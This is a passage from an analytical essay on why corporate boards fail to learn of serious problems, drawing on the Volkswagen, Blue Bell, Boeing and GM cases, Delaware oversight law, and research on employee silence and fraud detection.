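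The supervisory board was also poorly placed to judge what had happened. Hans Dieter Pötsch, its chairman for most of the inquiry, had sat on the management board from 2003 until the scandal. When German prosecutors charged Pötsch, Winterkorn and Diess with manipulating the market, the supervisory board's executive committee defended them, saying it saw no deliberate failure to inform investors. No court convicted Pötsch or Diess. But the supervisory board had reason to prefer an account that blamed only one chief executive, and only for a few weeks of carelessness.

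### Convictions and a contested settlement

In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four men, some of them former Volkswagen employees, of fraud over the smaller engine. It sentenced all four to prison but suspended two of the sentences. All four have appealed. The court had separated Winterkorn's trial from theirs and provisionally ended his case in July 2025, so no criminal court has decided what he knew.

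Rupert Stadler, who ran Audi and sat on Volkswagen's management board, is the exception among the top executives. A Munich court convicted him in 2023 in a fraud trial over Audi's larger engines and gave him a suspended sentence. The sentence became final in December 2025, when the Bundesgerichtshof rejected his appeal. His case adds little to what is known about the events of 2015. The supervisory board's own complaint was that he had failed to investigate Audi's engines from September 2016 onward, a year after the scandal broke.

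A civil trial might have produced more evidence about Winterkorn, but Volkswagen settled its claims against him and Stadler in 2021. According to Insurance Journal, Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Winterkorn had reportedly earned about €120 million before tax as chief executive.

In September 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurers' part of the deal. Volkswagen had not properly told them that the deal also gave up claims against about 170 other current and former board members, as ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026) explains. The company had also not let shareholders ask what Winterkorn and Stadler owned, so the court sent the settlements with the two men back to the court in Celle (Oppenhoff, 2025; Bloomberg Law, *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel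 Deal With Ex-CEO*, 2025).

Shareholders approved a revised settlement in June 2026, and the investors' association SdK promptly challenged it in court. The association argues that large shareholders with seats on the supervisory board agreed to a cheap settlement that protects them and their colleagues. No high court has ruled on that argument. If it is correct, the supervisory board had an interest in leaving some questions about 2015 unanswered.

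### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

American criminal law mostly does not limit liability to what people at the top actually knew, which makes deniability less valuable to leaders and companies. Volkswagen accepted responsibility for its employees' actions, whether or not any member of its boards knew of them, and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. In calculating the fine, prosecutors added points because a high-ranking person in the unit had "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense". Under that formula, willful ignorance raises a company's fine as much as participation does. Volkswagen neither adopted nor contested the calculation.

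German courts are still considering the same question in a case against Porsche SE, a holding company rather than the sports-car maker. It owned 31.5 per cent of Volkswagen in 2015 and had 32 employees besides its executives. Winterkorn was chief executive of both companies, and Pötsch was on both management boards. When Volkswagen's shares collapsed, so did Porsche SE's. Investors led by a British pension fund sued, arguing that Porsche SE should have warned the market as soon as its executives knew about the cheating.

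If Winterkorn did learn about the defeat device in Wolfsburg on 27 July, the investors say that Porsche SE knew about it too, because he was also its chief executive. A Stuttgart court disagreed in March 2023. It reasoned that German law obliged him to keep Volkswagen's secrets, so he could not have passed on what he had learned there, and his knowledge did not count as Porsche SE's (Insurance Journal's *Porsche SE Wins Crucial Ruling in Stuttgart Investor Class-Action Lawsuit* (2023)).

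The argument is stronger than it looks, because if a director's knowledge automatically counted at every company he served, he could put one of them in breach of the law by keeping a promise to another. But the result is odd for investors, since Porsche SE had stated that Volkswagen was supposed to warn it early of any risk to its survival, and the two companies shared the executive best placed to give that warning.

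The Stuttgart judges were much stricter about what happens inside a single company. They held that a management board must set up a system that brings it important information, and must ask questions when it has a specific reason to. Otherwise, they wrote, a company could escape its duty to inform investors by deliberately looking away.

In November 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof paused the case and asked the European Court of Justice how to read the underlying EU directive. It indicated that it leans towards a similar rule, under which a company must publish information that would have reached the responsible office in a reasonably well-organised company, even if it never did. According to Deminor's *Porsche Securities Litigation*, the German judges are also inclined, in general, to attribute a shared director's knowledge to both companies, though they see confidentiality as a difficulty. Deminor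 funds investors' lawsuits, so it has an interest in that reading.

The rule would change incentives considerably, because a company sued by investors could no longer defend itself by showing that the news had stopped two levels below its executives. It would have to show that its reporting system was sound. In Volkswagen's case, the managers' order to destroy the 2012 document would matter almost as much as what Winterkorn heard three years later. The rule would have less effect on a leader who had received a broad hint and asked nothing, unless the courts also enforced the duty to ask.

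## Boards that do not ask: Blue Bell and Boeing

The German judges in the Porsche SE case wanted executives to build a system that brings them important news. American courts have long expected something similar of directors. The leading rulings come from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, and they contain the best evidence for the fourth explanation, that directors stay uninformed because they never set up a way to be informed.

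In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected eight people with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three of them died. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders of both companies obtained board records and found very little in them about safety.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law dates from a ruling by Chancellor Allen (1996), *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors charged the company with breaking a federal law against paying doctors for referrals, and alleged that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise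 the staff.

Until then, directors had relied on a 1963 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court that they need not run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion. Allen read this narrowly. He wrote that directors may assume employees are honest until they have reason to doubt it, but that a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. Directors must therefore try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. He left the level of detail to their judgement, and accepted that even a well-designed system will sometimes miss a crime or let executives mislead the board.

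Allen thought Caremark's directors had very probably met this standard. Lawyers had advised them that the contracts with doctors were legal, an outside auditor had found no serious weakness in the company's controls, and employees had a confidential ethics hotline. He called the shareholders' claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that gave them little beyond a new compliance committee.

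Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, and gave it two branches. Directors breach the first if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system. They breach the second if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, usually by ignoring red flags. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job.

### Why shareholders usually lose

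Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Bad faith is hard to prove, and carelessness is not enough. GM's charter, for example, protected its directors from paying damages even for gross negligence.

The other obstacle is procedural. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they show that a majority of the directors could not make that decision impartially. They have to show this with public information and whatever board records they have managed to inspect, before they can question witnesses or demand the company's files.

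The Blue Bell case almost failed at this stage. The directors held fifteen votes, and the shareholder needed to cast doubt on eight. The trial judge counted seven and dismissed the claim against two executives. On appeal, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) found reason to doubt an eighth, that of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. Rankin had started in 1981 as an assistant to Ed Kruse, whose family ran the company, and the Kruses had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin.

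Allen defended the high bar by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to become directors. That is reasonable, but the high bar also makes a dismissed lawsuit weak evidence that a board did its job well. Glasscock came close to saying so when he dismissed the suit against GM's directors. He wrote that the shareholders' facts might suggest the board was negligent, but that showing directors "did a poor job of overseeing risk" does not show bad faith.

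### General Motors and Blue Bell compared

GM's shareholders argued that no rule required anyone to tell the directors about fatal defects or about lawyers' warnings of punitive damages. Glasscock accepted that the directors had not known about the ignition switch. He ruled against the shareholders because GM had a system for reporting risk to the board, and their complaint amounted to saying that the system should have been better.

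GM's directors did receive presentations on quality and safety, warranty cost figures, customer satisfaction surveys and even complaint letters from individual customers. In March 2012, a slide for the board's risk committee listed "quality incidents resulting in customer death/injury" among the events that could expose GM to risk. The next page named the people responsible for reducing the risk and stated that the board needed to do nothing.

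The shareholders' lawyer found it shocking that no director had asked why customers were dying. Glasscock pointed to the named people and their deadlines as evidence that somebody was dealing with the problem. The slide supports both views. It proves that GM had a reporting system, but it also shows how little the directors learned from that system, because GM's lawyers already had two warnings about failed airbags.

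Glasscock treated the $5 million threshold for telling the general counsel the same way. He wrote that, with hindsight, GM might have used other measures besides money, but that the threshold showed at most an overly bureaucratic company with "information silos". Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed his decision in February 2016, one day after the parties submitted the case.

Blue Bell's directors received much less. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant in 2009. They told the chief executive, Paul Kruse, who assured them that the company took this seriously. Ten months later, the inspectors found the same problem, along with nine other violations. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

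On 20 and 24 January 2014, an outside laboratory reported samples positive for listeria from the Oklahoma plant. The board met on 29 January, but the minutes do not mention either result, and the minutes for February and March do not mention listeria. In April, the directors briefly discussed plant operations and heard about a good report from an environmental regulator. In September, Greg Bridges, who ran operations, told them that a recent sanitation audit "went well". This was the only discussion of food safety in the minutes before the company began to recall products.

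The board met again on 19 February 2015. Six days earlier, Texas health officials had told Blue Bell that samples had tested positive for listeria, and a swab at the Texas plant tested positive on the day of the meeting. Nobody at the meeting brought up listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall four days later, and the directors heard about it two days after that. They did not arrange more frequent meetings. In March, after health officials had linked the ice cream to infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and his staff. On 20 April, the company recalled all its products.

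The trial judge had dismissed this claim too, for much the same reason as Glasscock. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. Strine reversed the dismissal. The complaint alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, no protocol required managers to report on it, and the directors had no schedule for discussing it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. Strine wrote that managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting of any company, so if that were enough, the oversight duty would be a "chimera". Blue Bell's compliance with some FDA rules did not help the directors either, because those rules governed what managers did and did not bring safety information to the board.

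Strine had also signed the order affirming the GM ruling, and he cited GM as a company that had a system. The distinction makes sense in law, but it shows little about which board was better informed, since neither had heard about a deadly problem that employees had documented. Safety is presumably as important to a carmaker as to an ice cream maker. Glasscock counted reports on quality in GM's favour because the quality of a car "necessarily invokes safety issues", whereas Strine gave Blue Bell no credit for general reports on its plants. Strine also wrote that he was examining only whether the directors had tried to create a reporting system, not how well it worked, so a board could probably satisfy him with a safety committee that met every quarter and heard only good news.

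Blue Bell also does not fit the fourth explanation perfectly. Kruse became chairman of the board in 2014, so at least one director had heard from inspectors about the state of the plants. Bridges told the board about the favourable audit but not the positive tests, which was at least filtering and may have been a half-truth. The court did not decide whether either man meant to mislead the other directors. The missing protocol still mattered, because its absence let Bridges leave out the tests without breaking any board rule.

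The directors also deferred to Kruse long after the deaths. In February 2016, they voted to replace him as chairman. When he threatened to resign as chief executive, they voted again and restored him as chairman. Only Rankin and the representative of a new investor voted against this.

### Boeing between two crashes

Boeing built the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a faulty reading set it off on both flights that crashed. Lion Air operated the first, in Indonesia, and Ethiopian Airlines operated the second, less than five months later.

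Shareholders sued the directors under both branches of the oversight duty. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed most of the suit to go ahead, as The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, reported. She held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second.

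On the first branch, Zurn followed Strine's ruling closely. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial and legal matters. The minutes showed no regular discussion of safety, and when the 737 MAX came up, the directors talked mainly about its production schedule, cost and sales. Managers had no standing instruction to report safety problems, and what they chose to tell the board was mostly favourable.

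The board's response to the Lion Air crash is more revealing, because the directors could not have missed the crash. About a week afterwards, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the aircraft was safe. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about the software, he disputed the article. The directors first discussed the crash together in late November, in an optional conference call. They treated it mainly as a legal and public relations problem, and did not order their own investigation or seriously consider grounding the aircraft.

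Muilenburg's assurances fit the deception explanation, or at least wishful thinking by management. But a new aircraft had crashed and a newspaper had reported a specific reason to doubt the company's account, so the directors had good reason to check it with somebody else. The information was available, since Boeing's engineers were already working on a change to the software. I think an independent engineer reporting to the board in November would quite likely have told it that one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. It is much less certain that the directors would then have grounded the fleet before March.

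The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create an ombudsman's office for employees. The directors admitted no wrongdoing and their insurers paid. Zurn had ruled only on whether the case could continue, so no court has found that Boeing's directors breached their duty.

| | General Motors | Blue Bell | Boeing |
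|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Risk committee until 2012, then the audit committee | None for food safety | None for aircraft safety |
| What directors heard | Quality reviews, lists of top risks, customers' letters | General reports on operations and one favourable audit | Occasional reports, mostly favourable |
| What they did not hear | Lawyers' warnings about airbags and the switch | Positive listeria tests | How the software could fail |
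| Ruling | Dismissed, 2015 | Allowed to proceed, 2019 | Mostly allowed to proceed, 2021 |

### Officers who must report, and records that shareholders can see

Until 2023, no Delaware judge had expressly held that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. According to Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, McDonald's shareholders alleged that the company's head of personnel, David Fairhurst, had consciously ignored red flags about widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim in January 2023. He reasoned in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that directors get their information from the officers who run the company day to day, so officers must also gather it and pass it on. An officer who sees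 a red flag in their own area has to deal with it or report it upward.

The law firm O'Melveny, in *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023), saw this as clarifying what many lawyers already believed. It could matter a good deal when problems are hidden from the board, because an officer who knows about a problem and keeps quiet may be breaching a duty. Joseph Sullivan, for example, was Uber's chief security officer, and the theft of its data clearly fell within his area.

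In practice the ruling has less force than that suggests. On 1 March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded once the problem reached them, according to Goodwin (2023), another law firm. The rest of the suit then failed on the procedural ground that an impartial board should decide whether to sue its own officers (Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023)). An officer who keeps something from the board therefore mostly has to fear action by the board itself, which must first find out. The duty also covers only officers, and most of the engineers and lawyers who held up the warnings at GM were too junior to count.

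Two years later, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to find out what a board had been told. Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect a company's books and records, and judges had sometimes let them see emails as well as formal papers. Amendments passed in March 2025 largely limit this right to formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received for meetings. Shareholders must also describe what they want and why with "reasonable particularity". If a company has kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce equivalent records. A judge can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and provides strong evidence that they are necessary.

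A case like Blue Bell's could probably still succeed, because its most damaging evidence was the lack of any safety discussion in the minutes, and much of the rest came from the FDA's inspection reports. Boeing's shareholders also quoted emails between Muilenburg and the directors, which would now be considerably harder to get. Companies now have more reason to make sure their minutes record a discussion of safety. That may lead some boards to hold a real one, but it also makes the minutes less reliable evidence of what directors knew.

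### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains how appointing tougher directors to a board that does not ask questions can backfire. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and for both jobs they need information that the chief executive holds. Sharing it brings the chief executive better advice, but it also helps the directors see when they should overrule a decision, and chief executives generally want to stay in control.

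Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive values the board's advice on a project at 10 and her control of the project at 40. If she expects an informed board to overrule her one time in five, her average loss from sharing what she knows is 8 (0.2 × 40), which is less than the advice is worth, so she shares it. If she expects the board to overrule her half the time, the average loss is 20, and she keeps quiet. The stricter board then lacks the information it needs to intervene well. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with directors who are friendlier to management.

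This formalises the worry that a chief executive tells a stern board less, but it applies poorly to safety. Blue Bell had a very friendly board, full of long-serving employees and people with ties to the Kruse family, and it still did not hear about the listeria. The model can explain this. A chief executive wants directors' advice on an acquisition, but may not expect useful advice from them on how to clean a factory. If the advice is worth only 1 in the example above, she will keep quiet unless the chance of being overruled is below 2.5 per cent. Even a friendly board may therefore hear bad news about safety only if it requires executives to report it.

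The model also concerns what chief executives choose to share. A standing rule that every positive listeria test goes to the directors removes much of that choice, because omitting one becomes a breach that somebody may notice. This is an argument for Strine's protocols over appointing more independent directors. But the rule also gives managers a stronger motive for relabelling.

### Whether asking would have helped

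Hindsight makes it easy to blame directors, and judges see these cases only after a disaster. *2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that oversight claims tend to survive when the facts are egregious and the company has suffered an "extreme corporate trauma". Boards that neglected safety but were lucky don't get sued, and neither do boards whose questions led the company to fix a defect in time. The rulings therefore can't be used to estimate how often a missing safety committee leads to harm.

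It is fairer to judge directors by whether they could have known in advance what to ask. Blue Bell's directors needed no foresight, because contamination is an obvious danger in a food factory and the company already paid a laboratory to test for it. A director who asked each quarter how many tests had come back positive would have forced Kruse and Bridges either to give the number or to lie. GM's directors had a harder task. If they had asked for a list of known safety defects, it would probably have left out stalls that engineers classed as an inconvenience. They would have done better to ask for a list of deaths in GM cars that nobody could explain.

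Lack of time only partly excuses a board for not asking about safety. Outside directors work part-time and cannot read laboratory reports or study flight software, but they could have read a list of Blue Bell's fifteen positive listeria tests over two years, which would have fitted on one page. A board can adopt a reporting rule in a single meeting, and the rule then saves directors time because managers have to sort the information. Lack of time is a much bigger constraint after a warning arrives, when directors have to judge whether management's explanation is true.

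The main difficulty for this explanation is that some boards ask and receive a false or evasive answer. Holmes evaded Richard Kovacevich's question about the Edison, and Volkswagen's managers could have answered their directors with genuine certificates. Delaware's judges take this into account. Strine cited a 2007 ruling, *Desimone v. Barrows*, in which the court dismissed a claim against directors whose managers had hidden from the audit committee that they were backdating share options.

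Asking questions protects a board from a dishonest executive only if the directors can check the answers against a source the executive does not control. Blue Bell's directors had such a source in the outside laboratory, which could have sent its results to them as well as to management.

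## What recurs across the cases, and how far they can be generalised

Blue Bell's directors missed an expert's findings, and so did directors at other companies. At GM, news of what an expert had found inside two ignition switches got no higher than one level below the general counsel. Benchmark alleged that Kalanick kept Stroz Friedberg's report on Otto from Uber's other directors. Holmes went further and told Theranos's board that drug companies had validated its technology, although Pfizer's specialists distrusted it.

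### Eight ways to keep a problem from the board

People in these companies used seven mechanisms besides holding back an expert's report, and four of them depend on a company's own procedures. The first is relabelling. GM's engineers classed stalling as an inconvenience, and Uber's security team classed a theft as a bounty. The second is a reporting threshold that leaves out the most senior people, such as the one that allowed GM's lawyers to settle a fatal case for $5 million without telling the general counsel. The third is handling a matter outside the formal process, as GM's staff did when they kept the airbag inquiry "offline". The fourth is waiting until the problem is fully understood, and at GM that wait lasted about twenty months.

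The other three methods limit what people can say, and to whom. Holmes decided who spoke to Theranos's directors. Uber used legal confidentiality when it had the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements, and Volkswagen says it followed its lawyers' advice when it told investors nothing. Holmes also used the crudest method, penalties for those who speak, when she threatened former employees with lawsuits.

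In the table, "partly" means the case shows a weaker version of the mechanism, or one aimed at someone other than the directors. "Alleged" means the evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit. "No" means only that the public record contains no good evidence of the mechanism.

| | Theranos | Uber | GM | Volkswagen | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Alleged |
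| Threshold short of the top | No | No | Yes | No | No rule at all | No rule at all |
| Handling outside the formal process | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Waiting for full understanding | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Control of who speaks to directors | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Holding back an expert's report | Yes | Alleged | Partly | Partly | Alleged | No |
| Legal confidentiality | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
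| Penalties for speaking | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Explanation that fits best | Deception | Deception | Loss on the way up | Pressure with deniability | Board did not ask | Board did not ask |

Volkswagen has the most partial entries because its employees aimed much of their concealment at regulators. For example, they presented a recall as an improvement, and a manager wanted to keep one engineer away from a meeting with Californian officials.

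No mechanism appears in all six companies. Experts' findings failed to reach directors in five, counting partial and alleged cases. These counts depend heavily on how thoroughly each company was investigated. Valukas's team could question GM's employees, but Blue Bell's shareholders worked mainly from minutes and inspection reports, which would not record a quiet threat to a plant worker.

The same mechanism can also have different explanations. GM's engineers probably made an honest mistake when they relabelled the stalls, whereas Sullivan's team fully understood the theft they were relabelling. A reviewer from another department might have caught either label without having to work out whether the people responsible were lying.

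### How well each explanation fits its case

Theranos is the clearest case of deception, since Holmes knew the bad news and told her directors the opposite. Uber also involved deception, but most of the proven lies were Sullivan's, and founder control adds little to the explanation. Until about 2011, GM fits the pattern of information getting lost on its way up the company. After that, middle-ranking staff knowingly delayed.

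Volkswagen's classification is the least certain, because the case belongs with Theranos if Winterkorn approved the cheating rather than avoiding news of it. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing had no system for hearing about safety, but executives at both companies also gave them reassuring news.

The chief executives of Theranos, Uber and Blue Bell had each received at least part of the warning, but as far as investigators could tell, GM's had not. A reform that only improves what reaches the chief executive would therefore have helped GM's board much more than the other three boards.

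Penalties appear in only one column, which is surprising because fear of punishment is the reason people most readily give for silence. One possible explanation, from research on how people handle bad news, is that many keep quiet without being threatened.

### Why people hold back bad news

In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, volunteers heard that another participant should call home at once. Some were told there was very good news for him, and others that there was very bad news. An actor playing the participant then walked in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 volunteers told him about the call. When the news was good, 82 per cent also told him it was good. When it was bad, only 26 per cent told him it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else.

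Psychologists call this reluctance the mum effect. Nearly all the volunteers delivered a message, but most of those with bad news left out the important part. Similarly, the published part of the May 2014 note to Winterkorn gave no cause for the excess emissions.

Two years later, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether it mattered who was listening. When the listener was a bystander, 85 per cent of volunteers passed on the news, whether it was good or bad. When the listener was the person the news concerned, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. People were therefore reluctant mainly to tell bad news to the person it would hurt. In a company, a defect is often worst news for the manager in charge of the product, who is usually the first person an engineer has to tell.

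Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. *The MUM Effect*, an explainer by the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson in which volunteers gave people their test results. The volunteers delivered bad results more slowly than good ones only when they thought the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate in order to look considerate.

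Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more evidence of real concern for the recipient. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. Among the 309 students he analysed, average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. But the students only imagined the conversation, and few engineers are as close to their head of department as the students were to the friend they imagined.

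The mum effect is not universal. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. If the same holds in companies, the effect is strongest for important messages, which are the ones a board most needs.

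An explicit duty to pass on news may also change what people do. In their own experiment, Head and colleagues had students play middle managers who were required to tell subordinates whether a budget request had succeeded, so the researchers recorded only how the students delivered the news. For bad news, the students chose a face-to-face meeting significantly more often than a phone call or a memo. For good news, they had no clear preference.

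The students in the experiment preferred to deliver bad news in person even though none of them needed deniability, which complicates treating bad news passed on by word of mouth as a sign that someone wanted it. The comparison is loose, because news travelled downward in the experiment and travels upward in a company. Still, a missing memo is weaker evidence of a cover-up than investigators may assume.

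### How common silence is at work

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Most of the 34 suggested that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. That resembles Uber, where about thirty people knew about the theft.

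| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of losing a job or promotion, or of other punishment | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming somebody else | 20% |

People could give several reasons, and some also blamed their junior position or an unapproachable boss. Fewer than a quarter mentioned punishment. This may be why the public record on GM and Volkswagen contains so little about threats. A company does not have to threaten employees to keep them quiet if they already expect to become outcasts or think nobody will listen.

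The 85 per cent figure counts people who had ever kept quiet, so it does not measure how many concerns they kept to themselves. These people had spent an average of four years in their jobs. If an employee has ten concerns a year and a 95 per cent chance of raising each one, the chance that she will have kept quiet at least once after four years is 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The interviews are therefore compatible with a company in which employees raise nearly every concern, and they do not provide the figure missing from the GM calculation, which is the share of warnings that each level passes on.

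The interviews were also about everyday matters. People most often avoided discussing the performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent), and 20 per cent mentioned ethics or fairness. Milliken and colleagues did not list product safety as a category, and an engineer who would not complain about a colleague's work might well report a faulty brake.

Later research mostly supports the idea that fear is only part of the problem. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. SIOP, a society of organisational psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be a more common reason than fear. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* pools 84 studies of almost 35,000 people and finds a moderate correlation (0.36) between burnout and a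 tendency to keep quiet. Either could cause the other, or a bad manager could cause both.

Managers sometimes stay silent for reasons unrelated to bad news. The University of Portsmouth's *A quarter of managers withhold feedback* (2026) describes an online experiment with 2,620 participants in which one in four people playing managers did not share feedback with the workers they supervised, even when it was positive. An investigator who finds that a manager did not pass on a warning should therefore check whether the manager also withheld other information.

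The Decision Lab also describes a 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 employees at a large public utility. Staff distorted information less if they trusted their supervisor, and more if they were unsure of their role. GM's lawyers, who disagreed about whether looking for trends was part of their job, fit the second finding.

### Who exposes what a company hides

Psychology can explain why people don't pass a warning up, but not how the problem eventually comes out. The best large sample for studying how problems come out concerns financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had initiated its exposure.

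In about 30 per cent of cases, the company itself exposed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Uber fits this pattern because it disclosed its breach under a new chief executive. Employees, outsiders and auditors exposed the problem in the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
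| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities regulator (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

No single group exposes most of the cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent, which suggests that reporters concentrate on the largest scandals. Famous cases such as Theranos may therefore make newspapers' usual contribution look larger than it is.

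Of the employees who came forward and were publicly named, 82 per cent said that as a result they had been fired, had left under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the person stayed unnamed. These figures make it harder to conclude from the table of mechanisms that five of the six companies tolerated dissent. Their employees may have kept quiet because they expected the same treatment, or they may have been punished without the public learning of it.

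Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In healthcare, people who report false claims against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers.

The study has two limits here. Companies settled nearly all these cases without admitting wrongdoing, so some may have been serious mistakes rather than fraud. Dyck and colleagues also recorded when the public found out, which could be long after the directors did.

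### How much stays hidden

The same economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, later tried to estimate how many frauds go undiscovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors while reporters and short sellers examined them closely.

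The method compares Andersen's former clients with other companies. The share of companies caught committing fraud equals the share committing it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators found old frauds at 3 per cent of the former clients but only 1 per cent of the other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds. The true fraction is probably lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some.

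The real estimates ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases the SEC pursued. The economists prefer 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7 to 14 per cent).

The estimate of hidden fraud depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. The economists compared the two groups before the collapse, and earlier research had found no difference in how strictly Andersen audited. It is harder to test whether nervous new auditors challenged borderline accounts that they would normally have accepted, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was.

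No comparable estimate exists for safety problems, and the figure may not apply to them, because a dangerous product eventually injures people and somebody may notice. But nobody who fell ill from dirty air could have traced the illness to a Volkswagen, and the software might have stayed secret for years without a small road test by outside researchers.

### The companies nobody writes about

If two thirds of frauds stay hidden, the known third are unusual because the attempts to hide them failed. The mechanisms in the table may therefore be the less effective ones, since a chief executive who was never caught deceiving her board would not appear in any court record.

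Successes are also missing, because a company has no reason to publish the story when an engineer reports a defect, her manager passes it on and the board orders a repair. Dyck and colleagues noted the same gap in their first sample, which left out frauds that a company stopped before the public heard of them. They thought that boards might be very effective at stopping such frauds, and called their own count of internal detections "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate".

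The sources also distort the picture. Most of the evidence about these six companies comes from prosecutors, shareholders' lawyers or investigators whom a board hired after a disaster. Prosecutors look for proof of lies and shareholders' lawyers for proof of neglect. An honest misunderstanding gives both less to use, so information could be lost on its way up to the board much more often than one case in six suggests.

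Severity also varies widely. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest fifth of the misstatements detected in company accounts make up 92 per cent of the total amount misstated. If safety failures follow a similar pattern, a few disasters cause most of the harm and deserve study for that reason. But those disasters may differ in kind from the ordinary problems that directors miss, and lessons from one group may not apply to the other.

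### Why a trait that every scandal shares can predict little

In all six companies, executives largely decided what the directors read. The same is true of most companies that never have a scandal, so it is not a useful warning sign.

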